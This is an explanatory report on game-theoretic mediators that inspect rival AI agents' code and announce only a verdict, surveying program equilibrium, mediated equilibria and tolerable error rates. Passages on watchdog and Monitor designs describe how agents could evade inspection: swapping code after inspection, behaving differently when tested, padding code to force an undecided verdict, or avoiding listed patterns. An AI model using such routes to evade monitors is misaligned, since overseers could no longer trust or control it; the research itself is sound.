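# Neutral mediators that inspect two AI agents' code and report only a verdict

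## Why rival agents might want a neutral inspector

A code-inspecting mediator is a third party, usually a program, that reads the code of two agents that do not trust each other and reports only whether the two codes meet a condition that both sides agreed on beforehand. The agents might be trading programs, negotiating assistants or any other software that acts for an owner. Their "code" is whatever determines how they behave, which includes source code, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that its training adjusts), its prompts and the settings under which it runs. The mediator's verdict is that the condition holds, that it does not hold, or that the mediator could not decide.

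Programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation in situations where players who can't would have every reason to defect. But an owner who shows an agent's code to a rival may lose more than the cooperation is worth. Rivals might therefore want a neutral mediator that inspects both agents' code and reports only a verdict.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual model for the first observation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player can cooperate by paying 1 to give the other 3, or defect by keeping the money. If both pay, each gains 2. If neither pays, each gets 0. If only one pays, the payer loses 1 and the other gains 3. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

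| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, describes nearly the same game in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). In his version, each player chooses between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 3. Every payoff is 1 higher than in the table, but the players' incentives are the same.

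Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. So both players defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

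Talking beforehand does not help, since a player that has promised to cooperate still earns 1 more by breaking the promise. Repeated play can help because each player can punish a defection in a later round, so cooperation is harder to achieve when the players meet only once.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and a computer runs both programs to determine each side's action. In the paper's example, two programmers decide whether to open some of their private disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

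Submitting a program that only outputs "cooperate" or "defect" is the same as choosing that action directly. But a program is also a file, a point that Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's early work on computer design, so another program can read it before acting. Each owner can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

When both owners submit this program, the comparison succeeds, both programs cooperate and each owner earns 2. If one owner submits anything else, the comparison fails, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched can earn at most 0. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which owners choose programs. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. It sustains cooperation in a single round, with no later rounds for punishment, because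 each program defects whenever the comparison fails.

He also proved a general version for any number of players and any game with finitely many actions. Programs can sustain every outcome that the players could produce by choosing their actions separately, at random if they like, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the dilemma above, that minimum is 0. The even split of 2 and 2 meets this condition, but so do unequal bargains. For example, if one program always cooperates and the other does so half the time, their owners average 0.5 and 2.5 respectively, and a suitable pair of programs can sustain that outcome. Readable code can therefore enforce a bargain, but it doesn't determine which one the players choose.

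These equilibria depend on the programs being able to read each other's code. A program that cannot see its opponent has to act the same way against every opponent, which returns its owner to the original game, where defecting is always the better choice. Making the program more complex doesn't change this. Oesterheld told Filan that a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates is no different in effect from one that simply cooperates. He also pointed out that a developer can deploy an AI system without disclosing anything about how it works, which makes these equilibria unavailable.

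The exact-copy test rejects programs that follow the same policy but are written differently, which matters for what a mediator would have to do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program that uses this test CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies, and credits earlier versions to Howard and McAfee. One extra space in the file breaks the match, and so does rewriting the rule as "if different, defect; otherwise, cooperate". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) relays an earlier judgement that the criterion is too fragile for practical use.

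Looser checks of an opponent's code can be worse than strict ones. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament, around 2014, in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

A more robust approach checks what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. Barasz and colleagues analyse a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's decision depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that both proofs exist. This holds even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

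This fixes the brittleness but loses an accidental advantage of the exact-copy program, which reveals nothing to a partner that passes its test because that partner already has the same code. When the two programs differ, each side has to show its code to a reader that did not already have it.

### What an agent risks by showing its code

If an owner shows an agent's code to a rival, the rival can run it and rehearse a negotiation until it finds the lowest offer the agent accepts. The rival can also look for inputs that make the agent misbehave and, if the code includes a neural network's weights, keep a working copy of the agent. Disclosure can hurt even in the bare dilemma, where there are no trade secrets. Barasz and colleagues built a second program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always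 defects. If the opponent's code shows that it cooperates with everyone, PrudentBot defects, gets 3 and leaves the opponent with −1. The researchers consider this the correct response and count it as a fault in FairBot that it cooperates with such an opponent. PrudentBot would not exploit an agent whose code shows that it cooperates only in return, but the agent's owner has still disclosed the rest of the code.

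### The watchdog and the monitors

Each agent shows its code only to the mediator, so its rival never sees it. The agent then bases its action on the mediator's verdict, whereas a program in Tennenholtz's model bases its action on the opponent's code.

*Daimons* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, contains a short but fairly complete sketch of the arrangement. The post defines a daimon as a computing process with a fixed purpose and a fixed budget of resources, which may not rewrite the purpose or try to enlarge the budget. In one example, two AIs, Peter and Paul, want to know whether they can trust each other, so they create a "Watchdog Daimon" together. Both can read its source code, so each knows what it will look for. The watchdog holds their code in its working memory during the inspection, and they can read only the part of that memory set aside for published results.

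Each AI then gives the watchdog a token, a kind of digital key, that lets it continuously read that AI's source code and values. The watchdog checks them against a list of forbidden patterns. If it finds any, it publishes a warning. Otherwise it reports that "Peter is currently law abiding" and says the same of Paul.

The post also covers the case in which the watchdog cannot decide because Paul's code has grown too long for the month's computing budget. The watchdog reports the shortfall, and the two AIs can then agree to lend it more resources, Paul can stop padding his code with comment lines, or Peter can stop trusting Paul. The last option matters because an agent with something to hide would much prefer "could not decide" to a warning, and can cause that result on purpose.

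The post assumes that no AI has cracked the security of the shared network on which daimons run, and the privacy of the working memory depends entirely on that. It does not explain how searching for a list of patterns would catch a program whose owner has read the list and avoided those patterns. One reader objected that forbidding a process to change its goals blocks something it is unlikely to do anyway, while leaving it free to adopt dangerous subgoals, such as making itself more intelligent. The post's author agreed that this needed an answer. The objection matters for an inspector, which must be intelligent enough to understand the agents it reads but simple enough for their owners to be sure of it.

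Game theorists had already studied mediators that play the game on the players' behalf, and a 2007 protocol had addressed how to verify hidden source code. The watchdog has a narrower role than those mediators, since Peter and Paul can still ignore what it publishes.

Douglas Reay took up a similar design in *Trustworthy Computing* (2018), part of a series of LessWrong posts on keeping AI systems safe. Reay imagines a group of AIs, the "posse", that agree on standards of conduct and act together against any AI that breaks them. Each member has its own Monitor program, which can read that member's inner workings and signals if the member stops complying. The admission of a new member goes in steps:

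1. Everyone, the newcomer included, reads the code of the proposed Monitor.
2. When all are satisfied, each sends a signed message to the Gateway, a simple program that controls access to computing power. The message approves one exact version of the Monitor, which it identifies by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does.
3. The Gateway launches the Monitor.
4. The newcomer writes a transparent version of itself that meets the standards, and gives the Monitor a key to read it.
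5. The Monitor confirms that this version complies and signals the Gateway, which launches it.

After a set number of days a more capable Monitor takes over, so that the newcomer cannot improve itself beyond its inspector's understanding.

Reay's main advance on the watchdog is the Gateway, which gives a newcomer computing power only after the Monitor has approved a version of it, and then launches that version. In *Daimons*, Peter and Paul learn something about the code that their tokens open, but nothing guarantees that this code controls them. The weak point of Reay's scheme is its assumptions about ability. Reay supposes a posse of 20 members, none of them far ahead of the rest, and admits that the program that hunts down a rogue AI may have to become too complex for any Monitor to check in time.

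### Four requirements

Tennenholtz remarks that one may view the computer in a program equilibrium as a mediator. Viewed this way, it is unusually easy to trust. It compares two files character by character, which leaves no room for misjudgement or favouritism, and it runs the same files that it compares. It does not keep the files secret, but the model does not require it to. A mediator that judges complicated agents and hides their code from each other does not automatically have these properties. Its users need assurance that it judges accurately, favours neither side, inspects the code that the agents will actually run, and keeps that code secret.

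The verdict has to be correct. A false pass, a verdict that the condition holds when it does not, can leave an honest agent with −1 when it could have had 0 by defecting. After a false fail, the opposite error, neither agent gets the 2 it would have earned.

The mediator must reveal nothing about the agents' code beyond its verdict. Even if it publishes only the verdict, the time an inspection takes can reveal something about the code, and anyone who can look inside the mediator while it works can disclose what they see.

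The code that runs must be the same code the mediator inspected, a guarantee called binding in this report. Without binding, an owner can submit a cooperative program for inspection and then deploy a different one, which makes even an accurate verdict useless. If the agent is built on a neural network, the owner may only need to change the prompt to change how it behaves.

The mediator also has to be neutral. If the two agents swapped places, their results should swap too, and the mediator's errors should not favour either agent. Accuracy alone does not ensure this, because a mediator that is right 99 times in 100 still puts one agent at a disadvantage if every error is a false pass for the other.

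## Mediated equilibrium: what a trusted third party can do in a game

Game theorists usually assume that a mediator is reliable and study what it could achieve, which depends on its powers. The weakest mediators privately recommend an action to each player. Others first collect private reports from the players, and the most powerful ones play the game for any player who authorises them.

### Private recommendations

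In 1974 Robert Aumann showed that recommendations alone can improve on what players achieve by themselves. Suppose two negotiating agents each choose whether to insist on their own terms or yield, with these payoffs:

| | Column player yields | Column player insists |
|---|---|---|
| Row player insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent insists and the other yields, for a total payoff of 6. In the third, each agent insists or yields with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 2.5.

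Now a mediator picks one of the three cells other than 0, 0 at random, with equal probability, and tells each agent only its own action. An agent that hears "insist" knows that the other has heard "yield", so it does best to obey. An agent that hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so it expects 2.5 from either action and gains nothing by disobeying. On average each agent earns 10/3, for a total of about 6.67.

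This is a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player can gain by disobeying the mediator while the others obey. The mediator draws one combination and tells each player only its own part. The recommendations have to stay private here because an agent that learned both sides had been told to yield would insist instead and earn 5 rather than 4.

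Recommendations cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither would follow advice to cooperate, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In other games, advice that everyone is willing to follow can make things worse. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) compares a game's worst correlated equilibrium with its worst Nash equilibrium, because real mediators may be inept or self-interested, and finds that in larger games the harm has no upper limit.

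### Private reports, and reports the mediator can verify

So far the mediator has known every payoff. If the players have private information, which game theorists call their types, the mediator has to ask for it. Françoise Forges studied this case in 1986 under the name communication equilibrium. In the procedure that *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* describes, each player sends the mediator a private message, the mediator chooses a private signal for each player, possibly at random, and the players then act. In equilibrium no player can gain by lying to the mediator, disobeying its advice, or doing both. Ruling out the combination matters because a seller's agent could overstate its costs and then use the mediator's advice in a way that an honest agent would not.

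*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between weak and strong mediators. Both only suggest actions, and players can choose not to consult them, or consult them and then disobey. Players can lie about their type to a weak mediator but not to a strong one, which can verify the type of any player that consults it.

Code inspection is a power of this kind, because an agent that hands over its code cannot pretend to follow a different decision rule from the one in the file. Inspection can go further than verifying a type, because a player whose type is known can still choose its action, whereas code that is certain to run determines the action too.

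Kearns and colleagues prove their results for "large" games, in which no player's choice of action can change another player's payoff by more than a small amount. If each player's payoff in such a game depends on its own type and not on the others' types, a strong mediator can make it an approximate equilibrium for everyone to consult it and follow its advice. The resulting play approximates a correlated equilibrium of the game in which everyone's type is known, and the error shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. For weak mediators, they prove a similar result only for congestion games, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same option, as when drivers choose routes through traffic.

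If the mediator simply collected everyone's type, computed an equilibrium and told each player its part, a player might profit by staying away, because the mediator would then compute an equilibrium of the wrong game. The researchers prevent this by limiting how much any one player's report can affect the advice to the others. They adapt the limit from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals' data.

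The theorem implies little about two agents facing each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player's choice changes the other's payoff by 3, which is more than either gains from mutual cooperation.

### Playing for those who authorise the mediator

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz gave the mediator more power in work that they published in 2006 and expanded in 2009. Their mediator plays for the players who authorise it, but cannot force anyone to do so. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, give a compact definition:

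1. For every possible group T of players, the mediator commits to a plan ψ(T), which is a probability distribution over the combinations of actions that the members of T could take.
2. Each player either chooses an action of its own or authorises the mediator.
3. If T is the group that authorised it, the mediator draws a combination from ψ(T) and plays it for them. The other players' own actions stand.

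The plans form a mediated equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to authorise the mediator. This means that uᵢ(ψ(N)) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, ψ(N∖i)) for every player i and every action aᵢ it could take instead of authorising the mediator, where N is the set of all players, N∖i is everyone except player i, and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff.

A strong mediated equilibrium also requires that, if everyone authorises the mediator, no group of players can make all its members strictly better off by switching to other choices together.

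In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator needs only a simple plan. If both players authorise it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. With the payoffs used earlier, this gives each player a third option:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects | Column player authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
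| Row player authorises | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Authorising the mediator earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, the same as defecting. Against a player that also authorises the mediator, it earns 2, while defecting would earn 0 and cooperating would lose 1. Authorising is therefore weakly dominant, because no other choice ever earns more and both alternatives earn less when the other player also authorises. If both players authorise the mediator, the result is also a strong mediated equilibrium, because no outcome gives both more than 2.

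Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, since a player that switches to the mediator while its rival defects still gets 0. But the player loses nothing by switching, so even an agent that expects its rival to defect can safely authorise the mediator. The plan closely resembles the exact-copy program in Tennenholtz's earlier model, but relies on an authorisation instead of a matching file.

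A mediator that plays for the players can do everything that a mediator that only recommends can. It draws actions from the same distribution, and if one player withholds authority, it plays the others' parts unchanged. Davis and colleagues also give an example in which it does far better. Suppose ten owners each send a job to one of two machines. The slow machine always costs its users 1.1 each. The fast machine costs nothing for up to nine jobs, but 1 each if all ten use it. Every owner prefers the fast machine whatever the others do, so all ten choose it, at a total cost of 10, and no recommendation can change that. A mediator that plays can send one job, chosen at random, to the slow machine, and threaten to put all the jobs it controls on the fast one if anyone withholds authority. Each owner's expected cost is then 0.11, compared with at least 1 for withholding authority.

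### When a mediated equilibrium exists

The mediator in these examples learns only whether a player authorises it. A mediator could also ask players for messages and act on them, but it doesn't need to. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) cites a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz showing that a "minimal" mediator, which accepts no message beyond the authorisation itself, can implement every mediated equilibrium. The designer can write into the mediator's plans the messages that the players would have sent in equilibrium. Each player then loses the option of sending a different message and gains no new options, so a player that had no reason to deviate before has none now.

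This theorem assumes that everyone knows the game, so it doesn't rule out a mediator learning something from an agent's code, which is usually private.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that every symmetric game, in which the players are interchangeable, has a mediated equilibrium with the largest possible total payoff. The mediator finds a combination of actions with the largest total and assigns the roles at random, so every player expects an equal share. If one player withholds authority, the mediator must be able to hold that player's expected payoff to no more than this share. Suppose the player chooses actions by some random mix. If everyone else used the same mix, symmetry would give all players the same expected payoff, which cannot exceed an equal share of the largest total. The others can therefore limit the player to that share under any given mix, and von Neumann's minimax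 theorem guarantees that a single random plan does so against every mix.

Groups are harder to deter than single players. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, a 2008 overview by Tennenholtz, states that in a symmetric game with n players, a mediator can achieve the largest total payoff and withstand deviations by any group of up to k players if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides n. For example, the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so the theorem covers groups of up to five. When k! does not divide n, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. With two players the condition always holds, so every symmetric game between two agents has a strong mediated equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Such an equilibrium also exists for groups of any size if the symmetric game has a non-empty core, which means that the players can divide the total payoff so that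 no group could do better on its own.

Real agents are seldom interchangeable. Davis and colleagues studied jobs of different sizes on machines whose delays grow in proportion to their load. They prove that with two jobs, the best mediated equilibrium can be up to about 21% worse than the best possible assignment. If delays can grow with load in any way, a mediator's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

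What a mediator can achieve also depends on how low it can hold the payoff of a player who won't cooperate. In *Mediated subgame perfect equilibrium*, Ewerhart and Zeng (2026) use a measure of this kind to determine which payoffs a mediator can implement among patient players. A standard optimization method can compute this measure.

### What a mediator gains by seeing more

A simple mediator, as Peleg and Procaccia call it in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, knows only which players did not authorize it to act for them, so it has to choose one punishment that works against anything they might do. An informed mediator sees what those players do and can tailor the punishment. If a player can go left or right and the others can block only one side, an informed mediator always blocks the side the player chose, while a simple one has to guess.

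*Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2007) introduced informed mediators with communication networks in mind, because a router has access to all the messages that pass through it. Its main result covers games in which all players have the same options and any players who choose the same option receive the same payoff. In these games, an informed mediator can secure the fairest outcome, meaning the one that is best for the worst-off player, even if groups of players deviate together. The result also applies to some games that are not symmetric, such as scheduling tasks of different sizes.

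A year later, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, set a stricter requirement that no group can find a joint alternative all its members prefer, whatever everyone else does. The mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this requirement without seeing what non-users do, but they show that this is, in a sense, the only game where a mediator with so little information can meet it. The Prisoner's Dilemma, as the standard example, therefore makes mediators look more powerful than they usually are.

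Informed mediators can meet the standard in some other games, and in many more if they can also promise payments. Tennenholtz gives an example with a fast machine, worth 6 to an agent that uses it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a machine halves its value to each agent. A mediator promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent then does best with the fast machine whatever the second does, and the second does best with the slow one. They choose different machines, so the mediator pays nothing. Promises that cost the mediator nothing work only for outcomes that are already Nash equilibria, so they could not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

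### The cost of punishment

Punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma does little harm to the player the mediator acts for, because the mediator only has to defect for someone who would have defected anyway. In other games, punishment can hurt the players the mediator acts for. Peleg and Procaccia describe three voters ranking five options, one of whom can get a better result by voting insincerely. The other two can deter this by threatening to elect the option that all three rank last.

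*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) argues that such threats will probably not work in practice, because punishing players who stay out can hurt everyone. For example, if one customer of a restaurant booking platform stayed out, a punishing mediator would send all its other customers to the same restaurant.

Their alternative asks each player for an action and for permission to change it. The mediator then looks for the combination of actions that maximizes the total payoff of the players who granted permission, without leaving any of them worse off than under the actions they submitted. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit "defect" and grant permission, it makes both cooperate. Granting permission is weakly dominant in two-player games, but not always in games with more players. In simulations with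 learning agents and random payoffs, the punishing mediator did as well as the new one with two players and two actions, but fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew.

Some games have no safe choice like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma table. *CoopEval* (2026) had language models design mediators for four social dilemmas. In two of them, Travelers and Trust, no design can achieve the cooperative outcome by making it weakly dominant for every player to authorise the mediator. Each player's decision then depends on what it expects the others to do.

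### Mediators that learn their plans

All these mediators follow plans worked out in advance. In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators to find their own plans by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agents learned at the same time, each trying to increase its own reward, and each had an extra action that let the mediator play for it. The mediator learned a separate policy for each group of agents that might authorise it.

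In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. When a mediator was available, agents authorised it to act for them about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate on each agent's behalf with a probability of 98% when both had authorised it, and about 1% when only one had.

Cooperation was harder to achieve with three agents. In a public good game, each agent could contribute one unit to a pot, which was doubled and divided equally among all three. A "naive" mediator, which only tried to raise the total reward of the agents that authorised it, would contribute on behalf of any two that did so. The third agent could then earn 4/3 by not authorising the mediator, compared with 1 if it did.

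The researchers added two constraints to the training. An agent that joins should expect at least as much as it would outside, and an agent that stays outside should expect no more than it would by joining. In this game, the ideal mediator contributes for a pair with a probability of 75%, which lowers the outsider's expected payoff to exactly 1. The trained mediator learned 77%. The gap between the two designs widened with more agents, as the average rewards show (on a scale from 0 to 1):

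| Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

How long an authorisation lasts also affects the reward. In a ten-round version with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved a reward of 0.478 when agents could withdraw every round and 0.986 when they had to commit for the whole game.

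The constraints on the mediator do not guarantee an even split of the gains, and an agent can have good reason to accept a mediator that passes almost all of them to its rival. Ivanov and colleagues tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 2 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and the second player could also sacrifice its own payoff, which gave the first player 5 and itself 0. The naive mediator's policy was always to choose the sacrifice, so the second player refused to authorise it. The constrained mediator mixed cooperation with sacrifice, and both players authorised it more than 98% of the time. The mix with the largest total payoff that the second player would accept gives the first player 3.5 and the second only 1, the same as it gets from mutual defection.

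### Mediating the choice of agent

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, when owners decide which agents to deploy. Choosing a model, prompt and tools is itself a game, because each agent's success depends on the agents it meets.

In one example, two owners prepare agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second owner can add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only Nash equilibrium, both owners use cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With two expensive models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23, but each owner could gain by departing from that arrangement. An inspector able to confirm which model and tools each agent uses would be checking the kind of condition these owners might want to agree on.

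Madmon and Tennenholtz consider mediators that restrict the available designs, pay for particular choices, recommend designs privately or control what information the owners receive. None of these mediators plays for the owners. Banning the tool in the bargaining example raises the owners' total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the second owner's from 3.90 to 3.85, so that owner would have reason to object.

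They also used data on how 13 language models, now outdated, had bargained with each other. When each owner chose freely, the only equilibrium paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both owners to Google's Gemini models raised the total payoff by about 11%, but only if the mediator also excluded one older Gemini model. If that model stayed available, the owners could settle on an equilibrium worse than the original. Recommending pairs of models, and giving owners vouchers when both followed the advice, raised the total by about 30%. The vouchers cost the platform about a tenth of the original total.

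### Who makes the final move

A proposal from an online forum discussion takes the idea of authorising a mediator to its extreme. Two AIs bargain until they agree on a joint decision procedure. They then build a new machine to run it, watch each other throughout the construction, transfer all their resources to the machine and shut down.

When a reader asked for a precise model, the proposer imagined a construction service. Each player submits a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Players can then transfer their resources to a machine, which makes all their later moves. In the equilibrium, everyone submits the same program and transfers everything to the machine built from it. That machine cooperates if all the players have done so and defects otherwise.

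The AIs don't have to show their own code, because they only need to understand the new machine. They also can't break the agreement afterwards, because they have no resources left to act with. But both give up control permanently, and any mistake in the shared program affects everything they own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can safely authorise a mediator to move on its behalf, because the mediator defects if the rival has stayed out and cooperates only when it controls both moves. A mediator that reports only a verdict leaves each agent to make its own move, so any cooperation has to come from how the agents' code responds to the verdict.

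The theorems also assume that the mediator will follow its published plan and that the players know this. They don't explain how two rivals could come to believe it.

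## What a bare verdict can and cannot achieve

Suppose the two owners in the Prisoner's Dilemma give their agents' code to a mediator that can only announce a verdict. In this simple version, it announces "yes" if it finds that both programs meet the agreed condition and "no" otherwise, including when it cannot decide. Each agent then chooses its own action.

### A perfect verdict without binding

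The natural condition is that each program cooperates after a "yes" and defects after a "no". Suppose both owners submit such programs, and a mediator that never makes mistakes announces "yes". If the owners can still swap their programs, they are back in the original game, where defecting against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 2. Both therefore switch to defecting and end up with 0.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, each program receives some information about its opponent's program before it acts. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that takes any action the player wants without changing the information the opponent receives. If both players can do this, programs that don't randomise can sustain only the Nash equilibria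 of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

Swapping the program after inspection is the most obvious deviation of this kind, but behavioural testing allows another. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a rival has seen only how an agent behaves on certain test inputs, the agent's owner can change what it does on every other input. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell them from the real interaction.

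### What changes with binding

Now suppose that a technical arrangement, such as a sealed computer, guarantees that the inspected programs are the ones that run. If an owner submits a program that defects after a "yes", the mediator announces "no", the other agent defects, and the owner earns at most 0 instead of 2. A pair of compliant programs is therefore an equilibrium.

Submitting the compliant program earns the same payoffs as authorising a mediator to play, so it is weakly dominant for the same reason. The compliant program earns 3 even against a program that always cooperates, because the pair fails the condition and the compliant program defects. So with binding, a flawless mediator that only reports a verdict can achieve as much in this game as one that plays for the agents. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with either mediator.

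To decide whether the condition holds, the mediator checks what each program would do after "yes" and what it would do after "no". These responses are fixed before the mediator announces anything, so the arrangement isn't circular even though the agents' actions depend on the verdict and the verdict depends on the agents.

The condition "both agents will cooperate" would be circular. The agents would cooperate if the mediator announced "yes" and defect if it announced "no", so either announcement would be true. The mediator could not determine from the code which one to make.

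Programs that read each other directly run into this problem, which is why FairBot depends on Löb's theorem. DupocBot, a version of FairBot that Duclaux and colleagues discuss, also depends on the theorem. It limits the length of the proofs it searches for, and two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. A mediator that checks responses to a verdict needs no such theorem.

### How many mistakes the bargain can survive

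Real mediators make mistakes. Let g be the false-fail rate, the probability that two compliant programs get a "no". Let f be the false-pass rate, the probability that a compliant program and a defector get a "yes".

An owner who complies, facing another who does, earns 2 with probability 1 − g and otherwise 0, which averages 2(1 − g). An owner who submits a defector instead earns 3 if the mediator wrongly passes the pair and otherwise 0, for an average of 3f. Defection does not pay if

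3f ≤ 2(1 − g).

With a false-fail rate of 0.1, the mediator can have a false-pass rate as high as 0.6 and still deter an owner who cares only about the payoff. But its verdict must be informative. If the mediator tosses a coin, f = g = 0.5, and a defector gets 1.5 while a complier gets only 1.

An owner who intends to cheat will submit whichever defector is most likely to pass, so f has to be the rate for that defector rather than an average over typical defectors.

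Small departures from the condition are harder to catch, but they also gain less. A program that defects only one time in ten after a "yes" earns 2.1 per pass instead of 3. With g at 0.1, this cheating brings no net gain as long as the mediator passes such programs at most 86% of the time. As departures shrink, this limit approaches the 90% rate at which the mediator passes compliant pairs. If the mediator couldn't tell slight cheating from compliance at all, some cheating would therefore always raise a program's expected payoff.

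Deterrence is only half of the matter, because some opponents will be defectors even when defecting doesn't pay. Their owners may have misjudged the odds, trained the agent badly or wanted to do harm. An honest owner has to decide whether relying on the verdict is better than staying out and earning 0. Let d be the share of opponents that are defectors and L the loss from cooperating with one. Relying on the verdict is worthwhile if

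dLf ≤ 2(1 − d)(1 − g).

The left side is the expected loss from false passes, and the right side is the expected gain from cooperating with compliant opponents. Suppose half of all opponents are defectors. In the standard game, where L is 1, the honest owner comes out ahead at any false-pass rate. If the loss L from being exploited is 100, as it might be when an agent controls a company's funds, f must be at most about 0.018. The table gives the highest acceptable false-pass rate in other cases, with g again at 0.1.

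| Loss from being exploited | 10% of opponents defect | 50% defect | 90% defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 0.2 |
| 10 | any | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

A mediator can thus be accurate enough to discourage cheating but far too inaccurate to rely on. At a false-pass rate of 0.6, with half of opponents defecting, an opponent that gets a "yes" has only a 60% chance of being compliant. At a rate of 0.018, the chance is 98%, which is just enough to justify risking 100 for a gain of 2. The rates a mediator can reach depend on how well it can read code.

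Errors also remove the guarantee that a program loses nothing by complying. Against an opponent that is certain to defect, a compliant program loses f on average, while a program that always defects loses nothing.

### Between full disclosure and none

A verdict gives each agent much less information than its opponent's code would. To study partial information, Duclaux and colleagues give each agent a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A rule they call a transparency map assigns a belief to each possible opponent. If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, the model becomes Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. If every opponent produces the same belief, it becomes the ordinary game. A separate yes-or-no verdict on each program is a transparency map with only two possible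 beliefs.

Their experiments use the same payoffs as here and a library of eight programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program has a level of caution, which is the minimum probability it must assign to the opponent being one it would cooperate with before it cooperates. The researchers varied transparency, the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. They tried signals based on how similarly two programs behave and on how similar their source code is.

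Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population in which more successful programs spread reached it. A caution of 0.5 required a transparency of only 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with source-code signals, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

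These thresholds are specific to eight small programs and depend on an assumption about two pairings whose outcome rests on an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but no longer at a single threshold.

A verdict can achieve more than one would expect from these numbers. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one, so it removes at most a third of the uncertainty. That is less than the fraction of 0.48 needed at a caution of 0.8. One bit is still enough for full cooperation in the verdict game because it answers the one question on which cooperation depends, while the signals in the experiments describe the opponent in general.

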